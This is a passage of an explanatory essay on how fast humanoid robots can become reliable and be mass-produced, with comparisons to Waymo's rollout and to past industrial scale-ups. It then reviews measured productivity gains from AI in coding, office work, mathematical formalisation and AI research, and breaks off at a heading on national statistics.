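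In April 2025 Physical Intelligence, a start-up in San Francisco, similarly reported that once its training data covered about 100 homes, its robot did almost as well in an unfamiliar home as a robot trained in that home. Later that year it let robots practise on real tasks and learn from their mistakes, which roughly halved the failure rate on some of the hardest tasks.

Data from one robot can also help another. Google DeepMind's July 2026 models could adapt to a new machine in a few hours, according to The Next Web's *Google’s new AI can now walk a humanoid across the room*. On more than 200 tasks, including pipetting liquids and tying a bow on a gift box, Gemini Robotics 2.5, which followed in November, succeeded 30 to 100 per cent more often than an earlier baseline and worked 20 to 30 per cent faster, according to 凤凰网科技's *DeepMind发布Gemini Robotics 2.5* (2026). These were laboratory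 tests, and a 100 per cent gain could mean a rise in the success rate from 40 to 80 per cent or from 4 to 8 per cent.

These results are good evidence that robots can become useful without 100,000 years of data, but weaker evidence that more data alone will make them reliable. If, for illustration, every tenfold increase in data halved the failure rate, going from 4 failures in 100 to 1 in 1,000 would take about 200,000 times as much data, because a 40-fold reduction is about 5.3 halvings. Practice can require less data because it concentrates on the cases in which the robot fails.

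Rare situations are the hardest to cover with recordings. If, for example, two brackets hook together once in 10,000 attempts, 1,000 recordings have only about a 10 per cent chance of including it. Goldberg points out that Waymo's driverless taxis, which have far more data than any humanoid robot, still rely on people who log in remotely when a car meets something unfamiliar.

### Does a robot need a sense of touch?

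Some roboticists think most of these recordings are the wrong kind. Rodney Brooks argues in *Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity* that no amount of video will teach a robot to use its hands as people do, because video leaves out touch. Brooks co-founded the company that makes the Roomba vacuum cleaner and now builds wheeled warehouse robots, which compete with humanoids for investors' money.

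His argument begins with speech recognition, image labelling and text writing, the tasks at which machine learning has done best. In each case, the computer learned from data in a form people had already developed to convey information to human ears or eyes. Telephone engineers, for example, had worked out which parts of a voice a listener needs to understand it. Nobody has done the same for touch, and there is no established way to record, store or play it back. A human hand has about 17,000 touch receptors that respond to light pressure, with about 1,000 in each fingertip. Some of them detect the faint vibrations of an object starting to slip.

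Brooks cites an experiment from Roland Johansson's laboratory at Umeå University. A woman picked a match out of a box and lit it in seven seconds. With her fingertips anaesthetised, she fumbled repeatedly and took about four times as long. This shows how much touch helps, but she still lit the match, despite having no practice at working with numb fingers. She could still feel forces through her muscles and the rest of her hand, which most robots can't do.

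Later results have weakened Brooks's case. Brooks quotes his colleague Benjie Holson, who devised fifteen challenges for humanoids that any eight-year-old could manage, and who listed the lack of touch and force sensing among the limits of existing methods. Holson has since said, in Scientific American's *He built the ultimate test for humanoid robots*, that he "wildly underestimated" what robots could do with cameras and simple grippers. He had thought robots would need a sense of force to insert a key and spread peanut butter, but Physical Intelligence's robots did both using only vision, after enough demonstrations.

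Brooks's argument about the hands themselves is stronger, because more computing power can't stop small gears from wearing out. Most industrial robots still use two parallel fingers or suction cups because nobody has made jointed fingers strong and durable enough for factory work.

Google DeepMind's July results for a humanoid with jointed hands varied widely between tasks, according to Humanoid Guide's *Google DeepMind demonstrates Gemini Robotics 2 humanoid control*. The robot succeeded in 92 per cent of attempts to unscrew a light bulb but only 36 per cent of attempts to screw one in. It closed a ziplock bag in 40 per cent of attempts and completed a dustpan task in 32 per cent. Touch may explain part of the difference between the two light-bulb tasks, since people can feel when the thread catches. A pair of fixed arms with simple grippers had a 74 per cent success rate at general picking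 and placing.

### The Mercedes test and the simulated humanoid

The 96 per cent at Mercedes is much better than most of those figures, but the task was narrower. The brackets were rigid, and the robot did the same job repeatedly after a few weeks of extra training on it. Apptronik's chief executive, Jeff Cardenas, said performance fell only slightly when the robot moved to the real production line, which is encouraging because robots often do worse outside the laboratory.

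As 宋 notes, Google DeepMind did not disclose how many attempts the robot made, how long each took or how fast the production line was running. If the robot succeeded in 24 of 25 attempts, its true success rate could plausibly be from 80 to almost 100 per cent, whereas 960 successes in 1,000 attempts would narrow the range to 95 to 97 per cent. It is also unclear whether an attempt meant placing one bracket or filling a whole container. If it meant placing one bracket and each container held five, only about 82 per cent of containers would be filled correctly.

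*Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* describes a different kind of test, which the testing company Artificial Analysis ran in November 2026. It gave general-purpose language models a simulated humanoid and ten tasks. The best model, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, succeeded in 61 of 100 attempts. Allowing for luck, its true success rate on these tasks is probably between 51 and 70 per cent. That is remarkable for a model used mainly for writing and coding, although a simulated test can't show how it would cope with oil on a real bracket.

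The results of such tests depend heavily on how much of the movement the language model has to control. Anthropic found that language models mostly fail when they have to drive a robot's joints themselves, but can complete real tasks when they supervise a controller that has already learned to move the robot. *Robot-Use Agents*, an essay from MIT, adds that such models leave long gaps between commands because they run slowly and depend on an internet connection, though its author expects engineers to overcome this. Companies' heavy spending on language models can therefore help robots, but mainly with planning.

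### Ten steps in a row

Most jobs have many steps. If each step succeeds with probability p, failures are independent and the robot can't correct its mistakes, a job with n steps succeeds with probability pⁿ. At 96 per cent per step, a ten-step job succeeds about two times in three (0.96¹⁰ = 0.66).

| Success at each step | 10 steps | 50 steps | 100 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 96% | 66% | 13% | 2% |
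| 99% | 90% | 61% | 37% |
| 99.9% | 99% | 95% | 90% |
| 99.99% | 99.9% | 99.5% | 99% |

Google DeepMind says its July models can automate chores with hundreds of steps, as SiliconANGLE reported. A robot that was 96 per cent reliable at each step would almost never finish such a chore without a mistake, so it must be able to notice mistakes and try again.

Retrying failed steps makes a robot much more reliable. Suppose the robot detects 90 per cent of its failures and gets one more attempt at each, with the same chance of success. Its success rate per step rises from 96 to about 99.5 per cent, and it completes ten steps in a row 95 per cent of the time. Better planning models should detect more failures, so more compute can make robots more reliable without better hands. But some failures are hard to undo, such as a broken glass or a bracket that has fallen behind a machine. A second attempt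 may also fail for the same reason as the first, for example because a bracket is bent.

Factories differ in how reliable they need robots to be, but a car plant gives some idea. The American robot maker Figure said in 2025 that its humanoids at a BMW plant in South Carolina had to place more than 99 per cent of parts correctly in each shift, with a target of no human intervention. A busy car line produces roughly one car a minute, so a robot that had to fill one container for each car would fill 480 in an eight-hour shift. At 96 per cent it would get about 19 of them wrong, compared with fewer than five at BMW's standard. Showing that a robot fails less than once in 1,000 attempts takes about 3,000 attempts without a failure.

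A robot that makes mistakes can still be worth using if people can fix them cheaply. Goldberg says Ambi's sorting machines drop a package a few times an hour, and people then step in to help. The company's totals of 100 million packages and 22 years of data imply about 520 packages an hour, so three drops an hour would mean a success rate of about 99.4 per cent. If each drop took two minutes to fix, one person could look after ten machines. At a success rate of 96 per cent, each machine would drop about 21 packages an hour, and one person would spend 42 minutes of every hour fixing one machine's drops.

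## How quickly could capable robots be built and put to work?

Manufacturers are on course to ship about 50,000 humanoid robots in 2026, most of them for entertainment, research or collecting training data. If output doubled every year, it would reach about 50 million in 2036. American aircraft factories doubled their output every year for four years during the Second World War, but it is hard to find any maker of complicated machines that has kept up that pace for ten years. Driverless taxis took about a decade to get from impressive test drives to a public service.

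### The robots that already exist

Factories had 5 million robots in 2025, more than double the number seven years earlier, according to the International Federation of Robotics' *Five Million Robots now Operate in Factories Globally*. Nearly all of them are pre-programmed machines such as welding arms. Factories installed over 600,000 robots that year, 59 per cent in China, but the total in use rose by only about 400,000, so roughly a third of the new robots replaced old ones. The federation expects annual installations to grow from 655,000 in 2026 to 806,000 in 2029. At that rate, about 7 per cent a year, they would double in ten years.

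Humanoids are a much smaller business that is growing much faster, and nobody knows exactly how many there are. Ngo's *China dominates global humanoid robot shipments in 2025, outpacing US rivals* (2026) reports that the research firm Omdia counted roughly 13,000 for 2025. Counterpoint Research's *Global Humanoid Robot Installations Reach 16,000 Units in 2025* gives a higher figure, and IDC counted around 18,000 (CGTN, 2026). The robotics federation's figure is about 7,000, because it leaves out robots under 140 cm tall and those meant for research or entertainment (LiveNews.co.nz's *Global Sales of Professional Service Robots Surge 24%* (2026)).

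Counterpoint has the most complete count of humanoid robot shipments for 2026. It found more than 22,000 in the first half of the year and over 16,000 in the third quarter, according to ПРАЙМ's *Поставки гуманоидных роботов в мире в третьем квартале превысили 16 тысяч* (2026). If the fourth quarter matches the third, the year's total will be about 54,000. Other counts for the first half range from 19,100 to over 30,000, according to ChinaTechNews' *Humanoid Robot Shipments Surge in China* (2026), but the highest comes from a Chinese industry alliance.

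Two Chinese companies, AgiBot and Unitree, shipped about three quarters of the humanoids in the first half of 2026. IDC's figures for 2025, which put the makers' revenue at $440 million, imply an average price of about $24,000. Small models cost less, and Unitree has advertised its G1, which is about as tall as a nine-year-old, for $16,000. Prices may not be falling much yet. AgiBot took in about 200,000 yuan ($30,000) per humanoid in 2025 and about the same in the first half of 2026, going by the revenue in Global Times' *Humanoid robot firms including AgiBot report rapid revenue growth* (2026). This is a rough guide, because AgiBot has other income and its mix of models may have changed.

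Few of these robots do the work people have in mind when they compare AI with the Industrial Revolution. Counterpoint Research's *Global Humanoid Robot Shipments Soar Nearly 300 Percent YoY in H1 2026* (2026) shows that more than 60 per cent went into entertainment, research and producing training data. Another 19 per cent served or guided customers. Only 13 per cent went to manufacturing and 5 per cent to warehouses and logistics, a total of about 4,000 robots. Factories install about 75 times that number of ordinary industrial robots in half a year.

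Counterpoint had forecast early in the year that logistics, manufacturing and the car industry would take 72 per cent of new humanoids in 2027. To raise that share from 18 per cent, makers would need to find very different customers in about a year. The robotics federation says companies still lack a strong business case for humanoids, particularly in industry, and that people often have to operate the robots remotely.

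### What companies promised and what they built

Tesla has made some of the boldest promises. Its chief executive, Elon Musk, predicted that it would build 5,000 Optimus humanoids in 2025. Omdia put Tesla's shipments at between 150 and 500, according to CGTN (2026). Counterpoint gave it nearly 5 per cent of the market (Robotics and Automation News, 2026), or about 800 robots, which is still less than a sixth of the number Musk predicted.

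In October 2025 Tesla planned to have a production line that could make a million robots a year by the end of 2026, according to Tesla North's *Tesla Q3 2025 Earnings Call* (2025). A year later it had installed most of the line and begun early production, though it has not disclosed how many robots the line has produced. Musk said the line would need at least another year to reach its full speed of about 20,000 robots a week. By comparison, Tesla built about 36,000 cars a week in the third quarter of 2026. Musk also said other companies would get their first robots around the end of 2027.

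Lambert (2026), in *Tesla pushes Optimus deliveries to late 2027, says hands still a problem*, reports that Tesla's engineers are still changing the robot's hands, whose fingers must be soft enough for delicate objects but survive constant use. The engineers also have doubts about the reliability of the custom gears, and Musk wants to be sure that a robot doesn't wear out after a month. The AI isn't finished either. Tesla plans to have 10,000 to 20,000 robots practise tasks to produce training data, so a large share of its early robots won't be doing useful work.

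A new kind of machine also needs new suppliers. Musk told investors that a maker of electric cars could buy wheels and windscreens from existing companies, but that "with Optimus, there is no supply chain" (AllMind). 易 (2026) reported in *Optimus开始生产，马斯克却给人形机器人降温了* that the robot has about 10,000 parts and that the slowest supplier sets the pace.

The Chinese makers have a better record. UBTech, which sells mainly to car and electronics factories, raised its 2026 target for Walker S robots to 5,000, up from 2,000 to 3,000. It shipped about 1,000 humanoids of all kinds in the first half of the year and, based on its market share, about 3,200 in the third quarter. AgiBot says it had built 20,000 robots in total by September, which is close to Counterpoint's counts. Factories can therefore already make simple humanoids by the thousand, but it is harder to make ones that customers need for work.

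### Doubling every year

If manufacturers make 50,000 humanoids in 2026 and double their output every year, then after n years they will make

50,000 × 2ⁿ

robots a year. Ten doublings multiply output by 1,024, which gives 51 million robots in 2036. The first few years look modest, with 400,000 robots in 2029 and 800,000 in 2030. The first million humanoids, which Altman suggested people might build before robots took over the job, would exist some time in 2030.

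By the end of 2036 the makers would have built about 102 million robots. The world has roughly 3.6 billion workers. If none had worn out, and each robot worked day and night and did as much as three people, the robots would add the equivalent of about 8 per cent to the workforce. That would be a very large change, but most of it would come in the last two years.

Forecasters expect slower growth. IDC's *From Task Execution to Value Creation* (2026) forecasts shipments of more than 510,000 in 2030, which would require growth of about 79 per cent a year from 50,000 in 2026. Omdia's forecast of 2.6 million in 2035, quoted in Rocking Robots' *Omdia AGIBOT leads in worldwide humanoid robot shipments and market share*, would require only 55 per cent a year and is a tenth of what annual doubling would give. Forecasts for such a young industry are unreliable, and shipments in 2026 have already grown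 faster than IDC's long-run rate. But past industries give some idea of how long fast growth can last.

| Product | Yearly output at the start | Yearly output at the end | Average time to double |
|---|---|---|---|
| US military aircraft, 1940–1944 | 6,000 | 96,000 | 1.0 year |
| US cars, 1900–1910 | 4,200 | 181,000 | 1.8 years |
| Smartphones, worldwide, 2009–2013 | 170 million | 1 billion | 1.6 years |
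| Electric cars, worldwide, 2011–2021 | 50,000 | 6.6 million | 1.4 years |

Electric cars, including plug-in hybrids, are the closest match because they also started from about 50,000 a year. They had large subsidies, existing car factories and buyers who already knew how they would use a car. After ten years, annual sales were about an eighth of what doubling every year would have produced. The world's car industry as a whole took about ninety years to go from 50,000 vehicles a year to 50 million.

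The aircraft programme shows what a government can do when it stops worrying about cost. The United States ended civilian car production in early 1942 and converted the factories to make weapons. Even so, Ford's bomber plant at Willow Run, near Detroit, did not reach a bomber an hour until 1944. US aircraft output more than tripled in 1941 but rose by only about 12 per cent in 1944. An AI company that wanted robots as badly as the United States wanted bombers might match that growth for the first four years, but it would still have six doublings to go.

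A new smartphone was useful on the day its owner unpacked it, but for some time factories that buy humanoid robots will usually still have to train them for the job and arrange the work around them.

### Motors, magnets and batteries

Making fifty million humanoids a year would take little raw material compared with making cars and lorries. At 60 kg each, the robots would weigh about 3 million tonnes, or roughly 2 per cent of the weight of the cars and lorries the world makes in a year. At today's average price they would cost about $1.2 trillion, around 1 per cent of world output, so customers could afford them if the robots did enough useful work to cover their cost.

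Some components would be much scarcer. A humanoid needs about 30 powered joints, not counting its fingers, and most have a motor, a gear and sensors. Fifty million robots would need about 1.5 billion joints. The gears have to be small, strong and almost free of play, because a slight looseness at the shoulder moves the hand by several millimetres. Makers need precision grinding machines to produce many of these parts, and would have to order more of them before they could increase output.

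Most of the motors use magnets made with neodymium, a rare-earth metal. Estimates of the weight of magnets in a humanoid range from about 2 to 4 kg. At 3 kg each, the robots would use around 150,000 tonnes of magnets a year, more than half of what the world now makes. China makes about 90% of these magnets, and its export controls disrupted Tesla's work on Optimus in 2025. Motors can be designed with fewer rare earths or none, but they tend to be heavier, and extra weight matters more in a robot's arm than in a stationary machine.

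Batteries should be less of a problem. If each robot carries 2.3 kilowatt-hours, the capacity Tesla gave for an early Optimus, 50 million robots would need about 115 gigawatt-hours, less than a tenth of the world's current battery production. But a battery that size lasts only a few hours of hard work, so robots that work around the clock will need spare packs or time to recharge.

These shortages look temporary. Manufacturers can build more magnet plants and train more people to run grinding machines, as battery makers did for electric cars. But each expansion takes a year or more, and suppliers won't pay for one until they believe the orders will come. Tesla's missed targets give them some reason to wait.

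### Waymo's long delay

Driverless taxis are robots that work among the public, and their history is the best evidence of what happens after a demonstration succeeds. Google began the project that became Waymo in 2009. By late 2010 its cars had completed ten difficult 100-mile routes in California without a person taking over. In 2012 Google co-founder Sergey Brin said ordinary people would be able to use the technology within five years.

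Waymo opened its driverless taxi service to the public in October 2020, but only in some suburbs of Phoenix, Arizona. It opened to everyone in San Francisco in June 2024. Paid rides grew from 50,000 a week in May 2024 to more than 400,000 in February 2026, doubling about every seven months. By then Waymo had at least 2,500 cars and served six American metropolitan areas, with several more about to open. It was aiming for a million rides a week by the end of 2026, which it would just reach if growth continued at the same pace.

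Rare events were the main cause of the delay. A car that drives 1,000 miles without help can still fail when it meets a fallen power line or a police officer waving traffic through a red light. Waymo could practise billions of miles in simulation, but its engineers first had to know which situations to simulate. They also had to prove that the cars were safe. American drivers have about one fatal crash per 100 million miles, so RAND, a research institute, calculated in 2016 that a driverless fleet would have to travel 275 million miles without a death to show with 95 per cent confidence that it was no worse than human drivers. Waymo had covered 127 million driverless miles by September 2025.

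Less serious crashes are more common, so evidence on them came sooner. Waymo estimates from those 127 million miles that its cars had about 90 per cent fewer crashes with serious injuries than human drivers would have had in the same places, and about 80 per cent fewer with any injury. The analysis is the company's own, but it relies on crashes that companies must report to the American government, and the difference is too large to be due to chance. The cars still have odd weaknesses. In December 2025 Waymo recalled the software in about 3,000 of them after some had driven past stopped school buses, and a power cut in San Francisco that month left many stationary at dark traffic lights.

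Getting permission and earning trust also took time. In October 2023 a car from Waymo's rival Cruise dragged a pedestrian whom another vehicle had knocked into its path. California suspended Cruise's permit, and General Motors, which owned Cruise, later gave up on robotaxis. Waymo also had to fit its cars with expensive sensors, map each city in detail, and set up depots to clean and charge the cars.

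Musk said in 2019 that a million Teslas would be able to work as robotaxis the following year, but Tesla's taxis started much later than Waymo's and are still far behind. By the end of September 2026 they had driven nearly 3.2 million km without a driver, eight times more than three months earlier, according to *特斯拉加速切割“旧故事”，马斯克回应“FSD入华* (苏, 2026). Waymo had driven more than sixty times as far by the end of September 2025.

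Humanoids could spread faster than Waymo's taxis have. A robot behind a factory fence can drop a part without hurting anyone, so its owner can start using it while it still makes mistakes. Developers also have far better AI than Google had in 2010. But Waymo started with cars, which factories already made by the million and which only had to move without touching anything, while humanoids have to handle objects and their makers are still redesigning the hands. Household robots will also be more like taxis than factory robots are, because they will work around children and on stairs, where a mistake could hurt someone.

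### Robots that build robots

All the industries in the table depended on human workers, whose numbers grow slowly. If AI and robots could do all the work, factories could use their output to make more robots and factories, and the workforce would grow as fast as factories could build robots. William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse call this possibility an "industrial explosion" in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*.

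In *The Industrial Explosion* (2025), Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar, also writing for Forethought, give a more detailed account. They expect three stages. In the first, AI directs human workers and raises physical output about tenfold within a few years. In the second, robots replace the workers, and the system of robots and factories can copy itself about once a year, even with present physical technology. In the third, very small machines build things almost atom by atom and might copy themselves in days or weeks.

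The one-year figure assumes that AI does all the thinking and robots do all the physical work. A rough check suggests it is optimistic but not absurd. The world's buildings, machines and infrastructure are worth at least three years of its output. If people consumed nothing and invested it all, the stock would grow by about a third a year and double in roughly two and a half years. To double in one year, the same stock would have to produce two to three times as much. Robots could provide some of that increase by working nights and weekends and by not needing houses or shops. But steelworks and chip plants, which make some of the most important inputs, already run day and night.

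Doubling could then speed up because producers learn. The price of solar panels has fallen by about 20 per cent with each doubling of the total number made, and economists find similar "experience curves" for many products. Suppose that each doubling of the robot economy also takes 20 per cent less time than the one before, starting from one year. The time for all the doublings together is

1 + 0.8 + 0.8² + 0.8³ + … = 1 / (1 − 0.8) = 5 years

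Ten doublings take about four and a half years, and the tenth takes only seven weeks. The formula gives infinitely many doublings within five years, which is impossible, so learning must slow down or some resource must run out. For the third stage, Davidson and Hadshar also cite duckweed, a small pond plant that can double its mass in two or three days, which shows that physics allows very fast copying. But a factory system must also make chips, bearings and cranes, while duckweed only makes more duckweed.

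Judging by past expansions, the first stage is the hardest to believe. Between 1939 and 1944, American industrial output a little more than doubled, with millions of new workers, a guaranteed buyer and unlimited public money. Davidson and Hadshar expect about five times as much growth in a similar time or less. AI could give every worker expert advice, and people who had lost office jobs could move into factories, but they would still need machines and buildings.

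Robot production would still depend on people after robots became useful. Suppose robots made 95 per cent of everything a new robot needed, and human-run industries supplied the other 5 per cent. If those industries couldn't grow, the same human effort would support 20 times as many robots as before, a little over four doublings, and then expansion would stop. For ten doublings, robots would have to make 99.9 per cent of their own inputs, including replacement hands.

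Some inputs also take longer than a year to expand, whoever does the work. Advanced chip plants usually take two to four years to build. A new mine typically takes more than fifteen years from discovery to production, though much of that time goes on exploration, finance and permits, and robots could dig faster than people. Permits can greatly affect how long even an ordinary factory takes to build. Tesla began building its Shanghai plant in January 2019 and was making cars there before the end of the year, but its plant near Berlin took about two years, partly because of environmental objections. Governments that fear falling behind might approve robot factories as quickly as Shanghai approved Tesla's.

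Energy would not limit the first few doublings. Fifty million humanoids drawing 500 watts each would use 25 gigawatts, less than 1 per cent of the world's electricity. But if the whole economy doubled ten times and used as much energy per unit of output as it does now, it would need about 20,000 terawatts, more than a tenth of all the sunlight that reaches the Earth. It would run short of places to put solar panels and ways to shed heat well before the tenth doubling.

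## What productivity gains from AI have been measured?

Nearly all of AI's measured productivity gains come from work done at a computer, because few robots do useful work yet. The gains are very large in some mathematics, moderate in most office work and hard to detect in national statistics. AI agents can now check proofs in weeks when people would have needed years, but output per hour in the United States is growing by 2.4 per cent a year, close to its average since 1947.

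### Single tasks

Two studies from 2023 shaped early expectations. Erik Brynjolfsson, Danielle Li and Lindsey Raymond found that customer-service staff resolved 14 per cent more problems an hour when AI suggested replies. Shakked Noy and Whitney Zhang found that ChatGPT cut the time professionals needed for short writing tasks by about 40 per cent.

AI slowed programmers down in a trial that the evaluation group METR ran in early 2025. Sixteen experienced open-source developers listed 246 tasks they wanted to do anyway on their own projects, and METR decided at random whether they could use AI for each one. Tasks took 19 per cent longer with AI, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 2 to 39 per cent. Yet the developers believed that AI had made them 20 per cent faster (Dubach 2026). People's own estimates of how much AI helps them are therefore weak evidence of productivity gains.

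METR began a second trial that August, with 57 developers and better tools. In a February update, METR (2026) reported that ten developers from the first trial took 18 per cent less time with AI, while new recruits took 4 per cent less. Both results are consistent with AI making no difference, since the intervals run from 38 per cent less time to 9 per cent more for the returning developers, and from 15 per cent less to 9 per cent more for the new recruits.

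The true gain was probably larger, because the trial missed many of the people and tasks that AI helps most. Some developers refused to take part if they might have to work without AI. Between 30 and 50 per cent of those who took part held back some tasks for the same reason. One said they avoided tasks that would take two hours with AI and 20 hours without it. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026) reanalysed the data and estimated a speed-up of 6 per cent overall and 25 per cent for the developer who gained most.

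A newer design avoids this problem by giving everyone the same task. In METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), participants had eight hours to speed up a program that trains an AI model. Those who used Claude Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what others achieved in eight with an older model, Opus 4.6, so the newer model made them 1.8 times as fast. Everyone in this pilot used AI, so it can't show the total gain over working without it.

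Trials outside programming have found smaller effects, though with models that are now out of date. In *Shifting Work Patterns with Generative AI*, Dillon and colleagues (2025) gave Microsoft's AI assistant to a random subset of 7,137 office workers at 66 firms. Those who used it spent two hours less on email each week, but the researchers detected no change in the amount or type of other work they did. In *Ambient AI Scribes in Clinical Practice*, Lukac and colleagues (2025) tested two AI note-taking tools with 238 doctors. One cut the time spent writing notes by about 10 per cent, and the other had no clear effect.

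Workers themselves report much larger gains. In a survey published in May, METR (2026) found that technical workers thought AI had made their work twice as valuable by March 2026 and expected it to make their work 2.5 times as valuable by March 2027. METR's own staff gave the lowest estimates of any group, perhaps because they knew about the first trial.

Records of what people do with AI are more objective, but they can also overstate the gains. METR (2026) used 5,305 transcripts of seven staff members working with a coding agent. A language model estimated how long each task would have taken an experienced engineer without AI, and the resulting time savings ranged from 1.5 times to 13 times. The researcher considers these figures a soft upper limit. Epoch AI notes of a similar estimate that people use AI to write some code they would never have written by hand. A programmer who spends ten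 minutes with AI on a chart that would otherwise take three hours has not saved nearly three hours if the chart was worth only ten minutes of work.

### Whole jobs

The Remote Labor Index tests whether AI can complete an entire paid job. Mazeika and colleagues (2025) collected 240 freelance projects in fields such as architecture, video and data analysis, along with the work human professionals had delivered. Evaluators compared an AI agent's work with the professional's. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* defines the "automation rate" as the share of projects on which the AI's work is at least as good as the professional's.

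On one test of practical work, the best agent scored 2.5 per cent in October 2025. Claude Fable 5 scored 15.8 per cent less than eight months later, and Claude Fable 5.2 scored 41.3 per cent in November 2026, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*. This is one of the fastest improvements on any such test.

The time people save depends on what they must do when the AI fails. Suppose that checking a result takes a tenth as long as doing the project, and that a person has to do the project from scratch whenever the AI's work isn't good enough. If the AI succeeds on a fraction s of projects, and we ignore its own working time, the average project takes 0.1 + (1 − s) times as long as before.

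| Share of projects the AI completes well enough | Overall speed compared with no AI |
|---|---|
| 2.5% (October 2025) | 0.93 times |
| 15.8% (Fable 5) | 1.06 times |
| 41.3% (Fable 5.2) | 1.46 times |
| 90% | 5 times |
| 100% | 10 times |

On these assumptions, a customer who tried AI on every project in 2025 would have lost a little time. The automation rate has since risen sixteenfold, turning that loss into a gain of about half. Further improvement would save much more, but time spent checking would still limit the speed-up to tenfold.

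Epoch AI tested models on 11 tasks from its own staff's work, from designing graphics to drafting short research articles (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). In October the best models met 65 per cent of the requirements on average (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026, *We tried to automate Epoch*). Fable 5.2 met about 82 per cent in November, but Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, reports that no model met the standard for an employee on any task. The models reused existing ideas, relied on their first attempts and struggled to pick out the important findings.

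These results seem worse than those from the Remote Labor Index, but the tests differ. A freelance customer usually describes the job in full and supplies the files, whereas an Epoch employee has to work out what is worth saying. Hong and colleagues say AI scores so much better on ordinary benchmarks because those mostly contain tasks that are easy to grade, and because companies sometimes train their models for them.

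### Proofs in days

AI's largest measured speed-ups are in formalisation, the rewriting of a mathematical proof so that a computer can check every step. In September 2026 Anthropic published the first complete computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. Dozens of agents wrote it in 11 days under one researcher, according to the company's *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2*. Mathematicians at Imperial College London had begun a five-year project with a more limited goal in 2024, and on that comparison the agents were more than 150 times as fast.

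A month later Axiom Math did the same for the classification of finite simple groups, a theorem whose human proof fills about 15,000 pages. Its *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026) describes how staff directed dozens of agents for 24 days and found errors in the published arguments, most of them minor. A team led by Georges Gonthier took six years, finishing in 2012, to formalise one early part of that proof.

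Formalisation is close to ideal for AI because it has no physical step and a program can check each attempt almost instantly. Agents can divide a long proof into thousands of smaller statements and work on them at the same time. In terms of the speed-up formula, AI can accelerate nearly all of the work, though people still have to check that the definitions mean what mathematicians intend.

In these two cases, people had also already found the proofs. AI has since found new proofs of famous open problems, but nobody knows how long mathematicians would have taken to find them, so any speed-up is hard to calculate.

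### AI research

Research on AI itself also happens mostly inside computers, but testing an idea takes far more compute than checking a proof. The best outside evidence is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). A small team spent eleven weeks reviewing Anthropic's internal data and interviewed about 15 employees.

METR compared how fast Anthropic's models had risen on the company's capability index before and after October 2025. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the later rate was 1.9 times the earlier one, with a confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR tentatively attributes about 80 per cent of the present acceleration to AI, and is confident that faster growth in training compute doesn't explain it.

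The estimate falls to 1.4 times when METR includes models from all developers. The difference may arise because Anthropic's earlier models were better than their scores suggested, which would exaggerate the acceleration, or because other companies tune their models more closely to benchmarks. Lorica (2026) points out in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that much of the evidence concerns tasks with clear answers. Anthropic redacted most of what METR found most informative, so outsiders can't check the strongest part of the case. A real acceleration seems likely, but its size is uncertain.

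Researchers may have to work more than twice as fast to double the pace of AI progress, because better models come from larger training runs as well as better algorithms. Cotra (2026) calculates in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that if algorithms supplied between half and two thirds of past progress, and compute grows no faster than before, algorithms have to improve 2.5 to 3 times as fast to double the overall pace. Cotra widens the range to 2 to 3 times to allow for uncertainty.

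Finding better algorithms also takes both researchers' work and compute for experiments. If the two matter equally, progress is proportional to the square root of each, so researchers have to become 4 to 9 times as productive. Cotra raises this to about ten times, because the easier ideas run out sooner when progress is faster. Anthropic's staff informally report a gain of about 12 times, which is consistent with that estimate, though METR's first trial showed how wrong such reports can be. If Cotra is right, making researchers ten times as productive only doubles the pace of progress, even in a field that doesn't have to wait for cells or patients.

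Code output gives a lower estimate. Anthropic's contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. METR researcher Kwa (2026) concludes that coding agents alone have more than doubled what a researcher at Anthropic achieves. This assumes that the code is as good and as concise as before, but AI often writes longer code than people do. In a common economic formula, research output is proportional to the amount of code raised to the power of coding's share in the work. If that share is a third, eight times the code gives 8^(1/3), or twice the research. Some of Kwa's colleagues disagree with him.

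Google DeepMind has given conflicting accounts. In October 2026 it reported no significant speed-up in its own progress, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet*. AI wrote most of its production code, but people still had to steer or contribute to about 88 per cent of code changes. Its index of capability had risen steadily, and the lab attributed one model's unusually high score to more compute and organisational investment. But in The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases*, published on 29 November, Koray Kavukcuoglu, now the lab's chief, called AI that helps to build its successors a major factor in recent gains.

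Both statements could be true if progress would have slowed without AI because new ideas were getting harder to find. But the October report deserves more weight because it was based on measurements, while Kavukcuoglu was speaking in an interview.

### Why the gains shrink

A large productivity gain on one task produces a smaller gain in the worker's overall productivity, and an even smaller one in the country's. Dubach estimates that writing code is 25 to 35 per cent of the work of producing software, which also includes deciding what to build, reviewing and testing. By the speed-up formula, making coding twice as fast speeds up the whole process by only 14 to 21 per cent. Making coding instantaneous would speed up the process by 33 to 54 per cent.

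Suppose programmers earn 3 per cent of a country's wages and spend 30 per cent of their working time coding. Halving their coding time would save 15 per cent of their working time, worth about 0.45 per cent of national wages. The national gain would be much larger only if many more occupations benefited or if software made other people more productive.

Some of the time AI saves doesn't increase output. An employee who answers emails faster may then wait for a colleague's decision, or go home earlier, which benefits only the employee. Some gains also come at a competitor's expense. If every estate agent writes better advertisements, people won't buy many more houses.

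*Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* (Humlum and Vestergaard, 2025) surveyed 25,000 workers in 11 occupations in Denmark and linked their answers to official records of pay and hours. Chatbot users said they saved about 3 per cent of their working time. The study compared workplaces that encouraged chatbots with those that didn't, and found no effect on earnings or recorded hours. It ruled out average effects larger than 1 per cent. But the data end in 2024, before capable agents were common.

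### National statistics

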